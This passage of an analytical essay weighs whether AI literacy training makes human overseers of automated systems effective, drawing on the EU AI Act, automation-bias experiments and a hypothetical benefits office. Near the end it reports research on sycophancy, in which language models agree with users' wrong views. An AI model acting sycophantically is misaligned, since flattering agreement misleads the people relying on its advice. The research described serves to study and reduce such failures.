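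She also still has a reason to file the certificate. The Bundesnetzagentur advises employers to record the content and length of any training and who took part, so they can prove compliance at any time. It also recommends checking whether the training met its objectives, but an employer that need not guarantee any level of literacy has less reason to check. The amendment may therefore encourage the compliance on paper only that critics of the old duty complained about.

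### Whether the duty on overseers fills the gap

The Commission responded to fears of a weaker Article 4 by saying that Article 26(2), which requires competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems, would remain. For the benefits caseworker, this is a good answer in the long run, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Until they do, Article 4 is the main provision of the Act that requires her office to teach her anything.

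Article 26(2) also covers only a small part of the AI in use. The Commission's staff document puts high-risk systems at no more than 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications. Critics of a general duty would say this narrow scope is right, because it directs employers' time to where mistakes do the most damage.

The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, but a system outside the high-risk list can still cause serious harm. An employee of the benefits office might ask a general-purpose chatbot for the appeal deadline before writing to a claimant. If the chatbot gives the wrong date, the claimant could lose the right to appeal. The bakery's chatbot might add "nut-free" to a caption because the phrase is common in descriptions of cakes. The Act would probably not treat either tool as high-risk.

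Both employees could prevent the harm if they knew that a chatbot can state false details confidently, and that they should check a deadline against the rules or a caption against the recipe. Someone could teach them this in a few minutes, for far less than €1,000. These cases are a good argument for a light duty on everyone who uses AI at work, which is roughly what the EU now has, but only if the training covers the right things. The Bundesnetzagentur's suggested content starts with the terms and history of AI, an overview of the technologies, and general opportunities and risks, so the bakery's employee could complete that stage without learning to check the recipe.

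## The case that human understanding is the wrong safeguard

Some critics of training and disclosure duties want people to have more protection from automated systems. They object that these duties rely on someone like the benefits caseworker, who has a few minutes for each file, to catch mistakes that the supplier or the office should have prevented.

The shared-address problem shows the appeal of this objection. A caseworker who has learned about it can dismiss the flags it causes, but the supplier could prevent them by removing the number of claims per address from the model, provided nothing else would have triggered them. The change would also work when she is tired, and for colleagues who missed the course. Fraud rings might eventually notice and file many claims from one address, so someone, though not necessarily the caseworker, would have to keep watching for this.

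### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input.

An agency can satisfy many of these policies with very little oversight. If a rule applies only to solely automated decisions, the agency may avoid it by having someone click a button to confirm each one, although the *SCHUFA* judgment has made this harder under the GDPR. A policy that stresses discretion allows a caseworker to override the model but doesn't make her better at judging when she should. A stricter-sounding requirement for "meaningful" human input still leaves someone to decide what counts as meaningful.

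The first of Green's two main claims is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and he doubts that training can fully solve the problem. Part of the problem is that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, as he told the Financial Times in comments about decisions to ban Gmail accounts. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reproduces those comments.

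This claim has to be tested in experiments with overseers, and "cannot" may be too strong. In the invented office, caseworkers clear 280 of the 350 honest people whom the model flags, but they also let 20 fraudulent claims through. That is far better than stopping all 500 payments. It still leaves 70 people a month without money they are entitled to, and the office can tell each of them that a person reviewed the case. A real office might do much better or much worse, and few offices know how well their reviewers do.

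Second, he claims that oversight policies legitimise faulty systems. When critics point out a system's errors, the agency can answer that an official makes the final decision. Courts and the public may accept this answer, which lets the agency deploy the system without fixing the errors. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing. The court required written warnings about the score and trusted judges to weigh it properly. Another comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to an image of a shoplifter. The police chief blamed poor detective work. The detectives should have investigated further, but blaming them implied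 that the department could keep the software if they took more care.

The second claim is harder to test than the first because it depends on what agencies and courts would have done if they could not cite human oversight as a safeguard. Some would have rejected the system, and others would probably have used it anyway with nobody checking it.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate for the task and to produce empirical evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

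The benefits office might test its caseworkers on closed claims whose true outcomes it knows, showing them the model's score for only some of the claims. If they decided no better with the score, the office would have little reason to buy the model. If they did better, elected councillors would still have to decide whether catching 130 fraudulent claims a month justifies wrongly stopping 70 payments, which no amount of caseworker training would settle.

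This proposal has problems too. Benefit claimants are a minority, and often an unpopular one, so voters may approve a model that treats them harshly. Banks and private employers have no electorate to ask. The councillors would also have to understand error rates, so Green's approach still relies on human understanding, though among people with more time and more power to act on it.

### The practice that automation takes away

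Even an overseer who once understood a system well may lose that understanding. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, which often includes emergencies. The operator spends most of the shift watching, then has to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but automation has removed the routine work that would have maintained it.

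Knowledge fades in the same way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought that operators given classroom teaching without practical exercises would probably not understand much of it or remember it. She also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

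Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same could happen with any checklist the benefits office gives its caseworker.

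Bainbridge's most basic objection is that if an organisation automates a decision because human judgement is inadequate, the human monitor has no good way to tell whether the computer has decided correctly. She calls the monitor's job "an impossible task".

The caseworker gets plenty of practice with wrong flags, because they are common. Missed fraud is much closer to Bainbridge's problem, because only 50 of the 9,500 unflagged claims, or 1 in 190, are fraudulent. If the supplier then released a much better model that flagged 200 claims a month, 190 of them fraudulent, the caseworker would see only 10 wrong flags a month and might well start upholding everything. The office would still wrongly stop far fewer payments than before, at most 10 instead of 70, but each person wrongly flagged would have less chance of a proper review.

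She may not learn much from her mistakes, either, because nobody will tell her about the honest claimants who never appeal. She may even remember their files as frauds she caught.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, if that is impractical, having them practice on a simulator. The office could have caseworkers decide some claims each week without seeing the model's score. Since nobody can simulate unknown faults, she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She also warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An office that seeds errors would have to consider this risk.

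Her paper only partly supports critics who would give up on training. She does say that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable. But she ends her discussion of operators' knowledge by suggesting that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to her argument, adds that engineers often treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although training, procedures and automation would seldom work without people's ability to adapt.

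### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one of the key tanks, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, but newspapers blamed human error.

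Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one pilot had raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in heavily automated Airbus aircraft, where they mainly monitored the systems, so Bainbridge's argument may explain part of their confusion. News reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

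Elish traces this pattern partly to how regulators certify autopilots. Under the US standards she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The standards have no category for a failure in the interaction between pilot and machine, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault.

A training record could put the benefits caseworker in the same position. Suppose she upholds the flag on the hostel resident, he loses his bed, and a local newspaper asks the office what happened. The supplier's instructions mention shared addresses. The office's records show that she attended a half-day course in March and scored nine out of ten in the quiz. On this evidence, the supplier disclosed the weakness, the office trained its staff, and the only fault is hers. The records don't show that she had to clear sixty flags that day, or that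 her manager refused her request for more time.

Training can also make it easier to blame the caseworker. Elish contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame for those overdoses. One difference was that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Before the course, the caseworker could likewise have said that nobody had told her about shared addresses. The course takes away that excuse without giving her more time or authority.

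This is a reason to keep better records rather than leave her untrained. The office could record what the course covered, how many files she had each day, which flags she could dismiss without permission, and any concerns she raised. An investigator could then see whether she had a realistic chance of catching the mistake.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. She examines a few well-known accidents, which show that operators sometimes get too much of the blame, but not how often. Operators may also deserve some of the blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking. But the safety driver had been looking down, possibly at a video. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not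 to charge Uber.

Lawmakers could shift liability from the people who oversee AI to the people further away who make choices about its design and supply, as the law review article *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes. That would give the supplier a stronger reason to fix the address problem. The caseworker should probably keep some responsibility, though, because psychologists have linked automation bias to whether people have to answer for their decisions, as Laux and Ruschemeier noted.

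### Why disclosure might fail

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider attack a different part of the system, the duty to give people information. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, looked at rules on loans, medical consent, contracts, police warnings and much else. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Lawmakers require disclosure so that people will make better decisions. It succeeds only if their decisions improve.
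2. For that to happen, lawmakers must choose a suitable problem and word the duty well, organisations must find and present the right information, and recipients must read, understand and use it.
3. Each group often fails at its part, for reasons that better drafting cannot remove.
4. Mandated disclosure therefore rarely improves decisions.
5. Even when it does, the costs usually exceed the benefits, and it can take the place of better regulation.
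6. Lawmakers should therefore stop relying on it and look for a remedy that suits each problem.

The argument is persuasive largely because a disclosure rule needs many things to go right. If ten tasks each have a 90 per cent chance of success, and the chances are independent, all ten will succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since a careful lawmaker will probably do several of the tasks well. A notice can also be useful even if some readers ignore it. But the calculation shows how a disclosure rule can fail without anyone performing very badly.

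Whether the three groups fail this often, and whether the costs exceed the benefits, are empirical questions. For the recipients, the answer depends largely on experiments with warnings. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also cite the rights that US police read to suspects, which between 78 and 96 per cent waive. A waiver does not prove that someone misunderstood, but in one study from the 1960s, all the members of Yale University whom FBI agents politely questioned about a draft protest waived their rights and regretted it when they later learned what that meant.

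They also describe an "accumulation problem". Lawmakers consider each disclosure separately, but the person who receives it has many others to read. The hostel resident may get the benefits office's letter in the same week as letters from a clinic, a bank and a former landlord, and each letter may be a reasonable length on its own.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) went further than the 2010 paper and wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The 2010 paper says that disclosure fails regularly but not inevitably, and that information sometimes helps people. It calls nutrition labelling relatively successful, although changing tastes may explain some of that success. Its criticism is directed at laws that require one party to give another standard information for a decision.

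The argument is therefore stronger against some rules on automated systems than others. It is a serious objection to putting error rates in the claimant's letter, but a weaker one to telling him which document to send, because following that instruction requires no analysis. It is weaker still against the supplier's instructions to the office, because staff can consult them for years, and against the US law that requires aircraft manufacturers to disclose failure modes to a regulator that employs engineers.

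In place of disclosure, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) advises policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then assess what would help. This advice is sensible but does not show that the alternative would work better. A ban on using shared addresses as a trigger could also fail if lawmakers worded it badly or nobody enforced it.

### What the person is there to do

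Lawmakers need to know what a human safeguard is for before deciding whether it works. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that they rarely make this clear. They often assume that people and machines are good at different tasks, and that putting the two together will combine their strengths. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". But combining them can also add new errors, particularly when control passes from one to the other. US regulators found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash, which was hardly enough time for the driver's judgement to help.

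Crootof and her colleagues identify nine roles that a person might have. The table applies them to the benefits caseworker.

| Role | What she would be there to do | Does she need to know how the model fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Find and reverse wrong flags | Yes, in detail |
| Resilience | Stop the model or take over in an emergency | Yes, especially the signs of serious failure |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Yes, enough not to repeat a bad reason |
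| Dignitary | Make sure a person considers the claimant's case | Somewhat; listening matters more |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Yes, if this is to be fair to her |
| Stand-in | Show that the process includes a human | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job in human hands | No |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system | Yes, in plain terms |

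An office cannot sensibly plan a course until it has chosen among these roles. The roles can also conflict. Managers who mainly want someone to sign for each decision may accept sixty files a day, but a caseworker who is supposed to correct errors needs a lighter load. Article 14 of the AI Act gives human oversight the general aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This suggests a corrective role, but it leaves the office to decide whether the caseworker should also hear the claimant's side or answer for the result.

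Crootof and colleagues want regulators to treat the person, the technology and the organisation as one system, and they take no position on whether a machine or a person should make a given decision. They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have had some success with this approach. For self-driving cars, a rule could require alerts early enough for a distracted driver to understand the situation before taking control, which would help the driver more than adding instructions to the manual.

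Defenders of training can accept most of this. Understanding may be necessary for good oversight without being sufficient. To help the hostel resident, a caseworker must both know that shared addresses cause wrong flags and be able to dismiss them. Trained overseers who still make mistakes may have lacked time or authority, so their mistakes do not prove that training is useless. Even the supplier who removes the address trigger has to learn from someone, quite possibly a caseworker, that it causes wrong flags.

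But training and time are both necessary, and it is a waste to provide one without the other. If the caseworker needs ten minutes to read a file properly and her quota allows four, the office is about 50 hours short each month for its 500 flags. Until it finds those hours or reduces the number of flags, she will have little chance to use her training.

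## Does training change what overseers do?

A caseworker may define automation bias correctly in a quiz and still accept a wrong flag from an automated system. To find out whether a course changes people's decisions, researchers have to give trained and untrained people the same automated aid, make it fail, and see who notices. The most careful experiments used simulated control rooms and are at least ten years old. Trials with recent AI systems are mostly small, and some have no untrained group.

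### Hearing about failures and meeting them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid's work by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two minor tasks, one of which was to record a reading every minute.

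In the first four-hour session, the students learned to find and repair faults without the aid. In the second, on another day, they practised with it. The experimenters told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students, but failed to report two of them for the other half. The experimenters gave feedback after each practice unit so that nobody overlooked these misses.

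The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| What went wrong in the test | Students who had only heard about failures | Students who had also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% made an omission error | 18.2% did |
| Second missed alarm | 22.2% made an omission error | 18.2% did |
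| Wrong diagnosis | About three quarters made a commission error | About the same |

The groups were very small. The researchers excluded one student for not following the procedure, and the percentages for the first missed alarm match 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. A gap that large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm. The students who had only heard about failures had now experienced one, and they seem to have learned from it what the others had learned through practice. This is a good argument for employers to have staff rehearse failures, because the first missed alarm in a real control room may cause the damage.

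Practice with missed alarms did not reduce commission errors, which 74 per cent of all the students made. Students who had this practice looked at the gauges more often when there was no alarm, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the others. They had learned not to rely on the aid to report every fault, but when it did name one, they checked its diagnosis no more thoroughly than the others did.

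Every student received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. But four in five missed the first silent failure on the same day they were told to expect failures. That should worry a supplier that plans to meet its duty on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual.

### Protection against the failure people have rehearsed

In an earlier experiment by the same group, the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead of failing to raise alarms. Students who had seen these errors checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid reported nothing. Bahner and her colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an automated system and how each one can fail.

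*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested whether the extra checking leads to fewer mistakes. In the experiment, 88 engineering students used a newer version of the simulation, in which the aid also carried out the repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Every student had to pass a test of manual skills and was warned always to cross-check, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. After that, it worked correctly for everyone until a false diagnosis at the end.

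Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 (20.4 per cent) accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with 2 (4.5 per cent) of the 44 who had seen it fail. This is the best evidence that seeing an aid fail reduces commission errors, provided the failure is of the right kind.

The combined figures hide a difference between shorter and longer sessions that matters for course design. Among students who met the final failure after only five correct diagnoses, 6 of the 22 without earlier experience of a failure accepted it, compared with none of the 22 with experience. Among those who first worked through 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were 3 of 22 and 2 of 22. The groups are too small to prove that the protection wore off, and in the longer sessions the students who had seen a failure still checked more of the necessary readings (97.4 per cent, compared with 92.0). But the combined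 acceptance rate of 4.5 per cent among students with experience is not good evidence of a lasting effect.

In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people on automation that was fully reliable, misdiagnosed faults, or missed them altogether. A week later, they tested everyone on both kinds of failure. People who had trained with automation that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Training had also given the groups different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the test.

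In the benefits office, a course built around the hostel problem might help the caseworker dismiss wrong flags, but it would probably not make her look harder at the unflagged claim with the forged tenancy agreement. She would also have to practise on missed fraud. The office can cover both in an afternoon for a model with one job. Training for the AI assistant is harder because it does several jobs and can fail differently at each. The office cannot rehearse every combination, so it would have to choose the tasks where a mistake does the most harm.

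### Looking without seeing

In the experiment with 88 students, 11 accepted the final false diagnosis. Six of them had skipped readings they needed, but the other 5 had opened every one. When the students accepted the diagnosis, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation and asked them what the readings had shown. Of the 5 who had opened every reading, 4 could not report them correctly. Three of those 4 remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the flow on the screen had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but accepted its diagnosis anyway, without a clear reason.

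The same thing had happened in a companion experiment with 56 students, some of whom worked without an aid. Eighteen followed a false diagnosis, and 11 of them had looked at all the information needed to reject it. The students who caught the mistake had spent longer on each reading when it did not fit the diagnosis.

These results support Bainbridge's warning that people can fill in a log without noticing the numbers. If a caseworker opened the hostel's letter only because a checklist required it, the office's computer would still record that she had opened the file. The time she spent on it would be better evidence of whether she had read it properly, but still weak, because an experienced person can understand a short letter quickly.

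### Whether automation bias can be prevented

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Critics of training can reasonably cite this, but Manzey, one of the review's two authors, also ran the experiments in which training with failures helped. In 2012, he and his colleagues suggested that direct experience of failures might be an effective countermeasure.

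The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". Two students in 44 still followed the false diagnosis after seeing the aid fail, and 2 in 11 still overlooked a missed alarm after practising on missed alarms. There is some reason to hope that training can halve the error rate, but it cannot bring the rate close to zero, so an employer who needs that should look for a technical safeguard.

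The review also reports that people become complacent, meaning they stop monitoring an automated system properly, when other tasks compete for their attention. "Simple practice" does not overcome this, so a course is unlikely to make up for a quota of sixty flags a day.

The laboratory conditions also differed from those of real workplaces. The students worked for only a few hours, on equipment that was new to them, and knew they were being studied. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real workplaces such effects develop over months and years. The students' trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses in a row. A radiologist or a bank's credit officer may see thousands of correct outputs between two serious errors, and none of these experiments could test how much of a lesson would remain after that many.

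### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

Professional experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. In the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cited, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 images to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced readers classified 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7 and 19.8 per cent correctly, respectively.

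These radiologists were in much the same position as the students who had not seen the aid fail. They knew their own job, but they had only seen the system give ten correct answers in a row.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given the recommendations unaltered, while the other half were given a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

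Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score averages all six cases, though only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed recommendations scored an average of about 28 points lower on the cases with errors.

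The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because both groups had taken the course. The 14 points measure the harm that wrong advice does to trained doctors. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, in which case the course achieved nothing, or they might have lost 25, in which case it prevented almost half the damage. The trial does show that a large bias remained after 20 hours of training, including training in critical evaluation. That is more training than most employers will ever provide, and the result should trouble anyone who would let a hospital rely on a trained doctor as its only safeguard.

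A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested on-screen cues instead of training. It gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged from the judgements of three other models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

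The trained doctors evidently had room to improve, and a prompt at the moment of decision gave them some of the help that the course had not. The comparison does not show that cues work better than training, because all the doctors had been trained. The traffic light also did part of the doctors' job by marking which recommendations to doubt. Doctors may come to rely on the light as they relied on the recommendations, and it will show green for a wrong answer if all three models make the same mistake.

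Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these trials, but this may not make them easier to oversee. Bahner and colleagues cite several studies in which people became complacent because a system was highly and consistently reliable.

### More suspicion is not more understanding

A trainer can get reviewers to catch more errors simply by frightening them, but they will then reject more good work too. Trainers therefore have to count both the errors reviewers catch and the good work they reject.

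Psychologists use signal detection theory for this. In the case of a reviewer, a *hit* is a wrong output that she overrides, and a *false alarm* is a good output that she overrides. Her ability to tell the two apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who overrides good and bad outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, however many she overrides. The formula assumes that her evidence for an error varies in the same bell-shaped way for good outputs as for wrong ones.

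Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. Before training, she catches 4 of the 10 and wrongly overrides 5 of the 90 good ones. Her hit rate is 0.40 and her false-alarm rate is 0.056, so d′ is −0.253 + 1.593, or about 1.34. The 6 wrong outputs she misses and the 5 good ones she overrides leave 11 errors in the final decisions.

After a course on the dangers of AI, she catches 7 of the 10 bad outputs, but she now overrides 27 of the 90 good ones. Her hit rate is 0.70 and her false-alarm rate is 0.30, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05. The final decisions contain 30 errors, made up of the 3 bad outputs she missed and the 27 good ones she overrode.

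| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught, of 10 | Good outputs overridden, of 90 | d′ | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Before the course | 4 | 5 | 1.34 | 11 |
| After the course | 7 | 27 | 1.05 | 30 |
| More suspicious, no worse at telling the difference | 7 | 19 | 1.33 | 22 |
| Better at telling the difference | 7 | 5 | 2.12 | 8 |

If the course had only made her more suspicious, the 3 extra catches would have come with about 14 more false alarms. They came with 22 more, so she has also become slightly worse at telling good outputs from bad. A course that taught her what the wrong outputs look like could have produced the results in the last row.

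Counting final errors also ignores that one kind of mistake can do much more harm than the other. By that count, the reviewer before the course does slightly worse than someone who accepts everything. But if a missed error is a missed cancer and a false alarm is a second scan, she is well worth having. Even the frightened reviewer might be an improvement if a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm (22 extra false alarms divided by 3 extra catches). An employer should settle this ratio before deciding what the training is for.

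The same arithmetic shows how much knowing a failure mode helps in the benefits office. A caseworker who dismisses 100 flags at random has a d′ of 0. If she dismisses the 100 shared-address flags instead, her d′ is about 1.2, even though she is no more suspicious of the model.

Some evidence suggests that general suspicion does not help. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports two experiments in which Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that got worse as the experiment went on. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

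Seeing a system fail can also change how much people use it without showing them which outputs to doubt. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid to use the tool on more diagrams, each of which earned them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Based on the success rates they had just seen, each try was worth about 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, so people lowered their bids by much less than the drop in value. They had to write the prompts themselves, which may partly explain their low bids for the tool that failed only once. Whether the failures came on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

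### Trials that include untrained people

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned pupils in their last years of secondary school to a control group or a training group, which was given a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and adopted the wrong ones 52.1 per cent of the time. According to a summary on the University of Warwick's website, the text did not significantly reduce that rate, but it made pupils ignore more of the correct advice.

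In the terms of the reviewer's example, false alarms rose but hits did not clearly rise with them. Advocates of AI literacy should worry about this result most, because many organisations will provide only a short text. Such a text is also rather weak training. The pupils read about failures in general but did not practise on any, much like the students in the simulated spacecraft who had only heard that the aid could fail.

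A more practical course did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15 on how language models work and fail. The pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer, and revising the prompt. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot, as did pupils who had not attended. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

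The pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the inadequate prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent in the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their final marks were a little higher, 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

Clerc and colleagues used d′ to measure how well the pupils distinguished good prompts from inadequate ones. It averaged 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, but a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The two groups did not differ in their general readiness to accept prompts. The researchers suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on a problem, by rewriting the prompt or asking again, more than it helped them notice one. Untrained pupils, but not trained ones, also did worse when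 they replaced a good prompt with their own, which suggests that overriding a system well takes skill too.

The result is uncertain because the school's timetable decided which classes attended, and the 76 trained pupils may already have been better at science than the 40 others. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond two days or would hold for adults whose job is to check decisions about other people.

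Training can also aim to make people rely on a system more. *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform* (Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues, 2025) tested such training on 18 dental students, who predicted whether removing deep decay would expose the living pulp of a tooth. The AI was right in 78 per cent of cases, more often than the students, so relying on it more could improve their accuracy. Nine students received an hour's training on how the model worked, its accuracy and its drawbacks, with practice in reading X-rays. They agreed with the AI in 83 per cent of the 292 cases, compared with 76 per cent for the other nine. The trained students were right in 69 per cent of cases and the others in 68 per cent.

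With so few students, neither difference is reliable, and the trial was intended mainly as preparation for a larger one. But it illustrates why neither a rise nor a fall in agreement is a good measure of training, since the trained students sided with a better judge more often but were hardly more accurate as a result.

Some trials measure self-ratings and attitudes rather than mistakes. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who role-played a language model in training rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 in a control group. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, perhaps because both groups' material discussed AI's limitations. Higher self-ratings may not predict behaviour. In the French study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI, including their trust in it, had almost no correlation with their marks.

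Training may also help by changing what the system produces. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with an AI assistant, and then made a final decision. They did this before and after a course in writing prompts, which was either general or specifically about sycophancy. After the course, the assistant repeated people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice. But mistakes in the conversation still spread into its later answers, and the researchers doubt that prompting skills and AI literacy are enough on their own.

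A caseworker could run into the same problem. If she asks the office's AI assistant, "This looks like fraud, doesn't it?", it may agree because of how she phrased the question. She would do better to ask what evidence the file contains for and against fraud, and someone can teach her that in a minute.

### A practice session for the caseworker

The control-room experiments suggest training the caseworker by having them decide old claims and get immediate feedback. The benefits office could use 40 closed claims whose true outcomes it has established.

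| Practice files | What the caseworker would learn |
|---|---|
| 14 wrong flags, 6 of them caused by shared addresses | What the known failure mode looks like in a file |
| 10 correct flags, 2 of them with forged hostel letters | That a shared address does not prove honesty |
| 12 honest claims without a flag | That most unflagged claims are fine |
| 4 fraudulent claims without a flag | That the model's silence is not proof |

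The two forged letters matter because without them she could get every hostel case right by dismissing it, and would leave with a new bias in place of the old one. The correct flags and the honest unflagged claims have a similar purpose, because they let the trainer count false alarms as well as hits.

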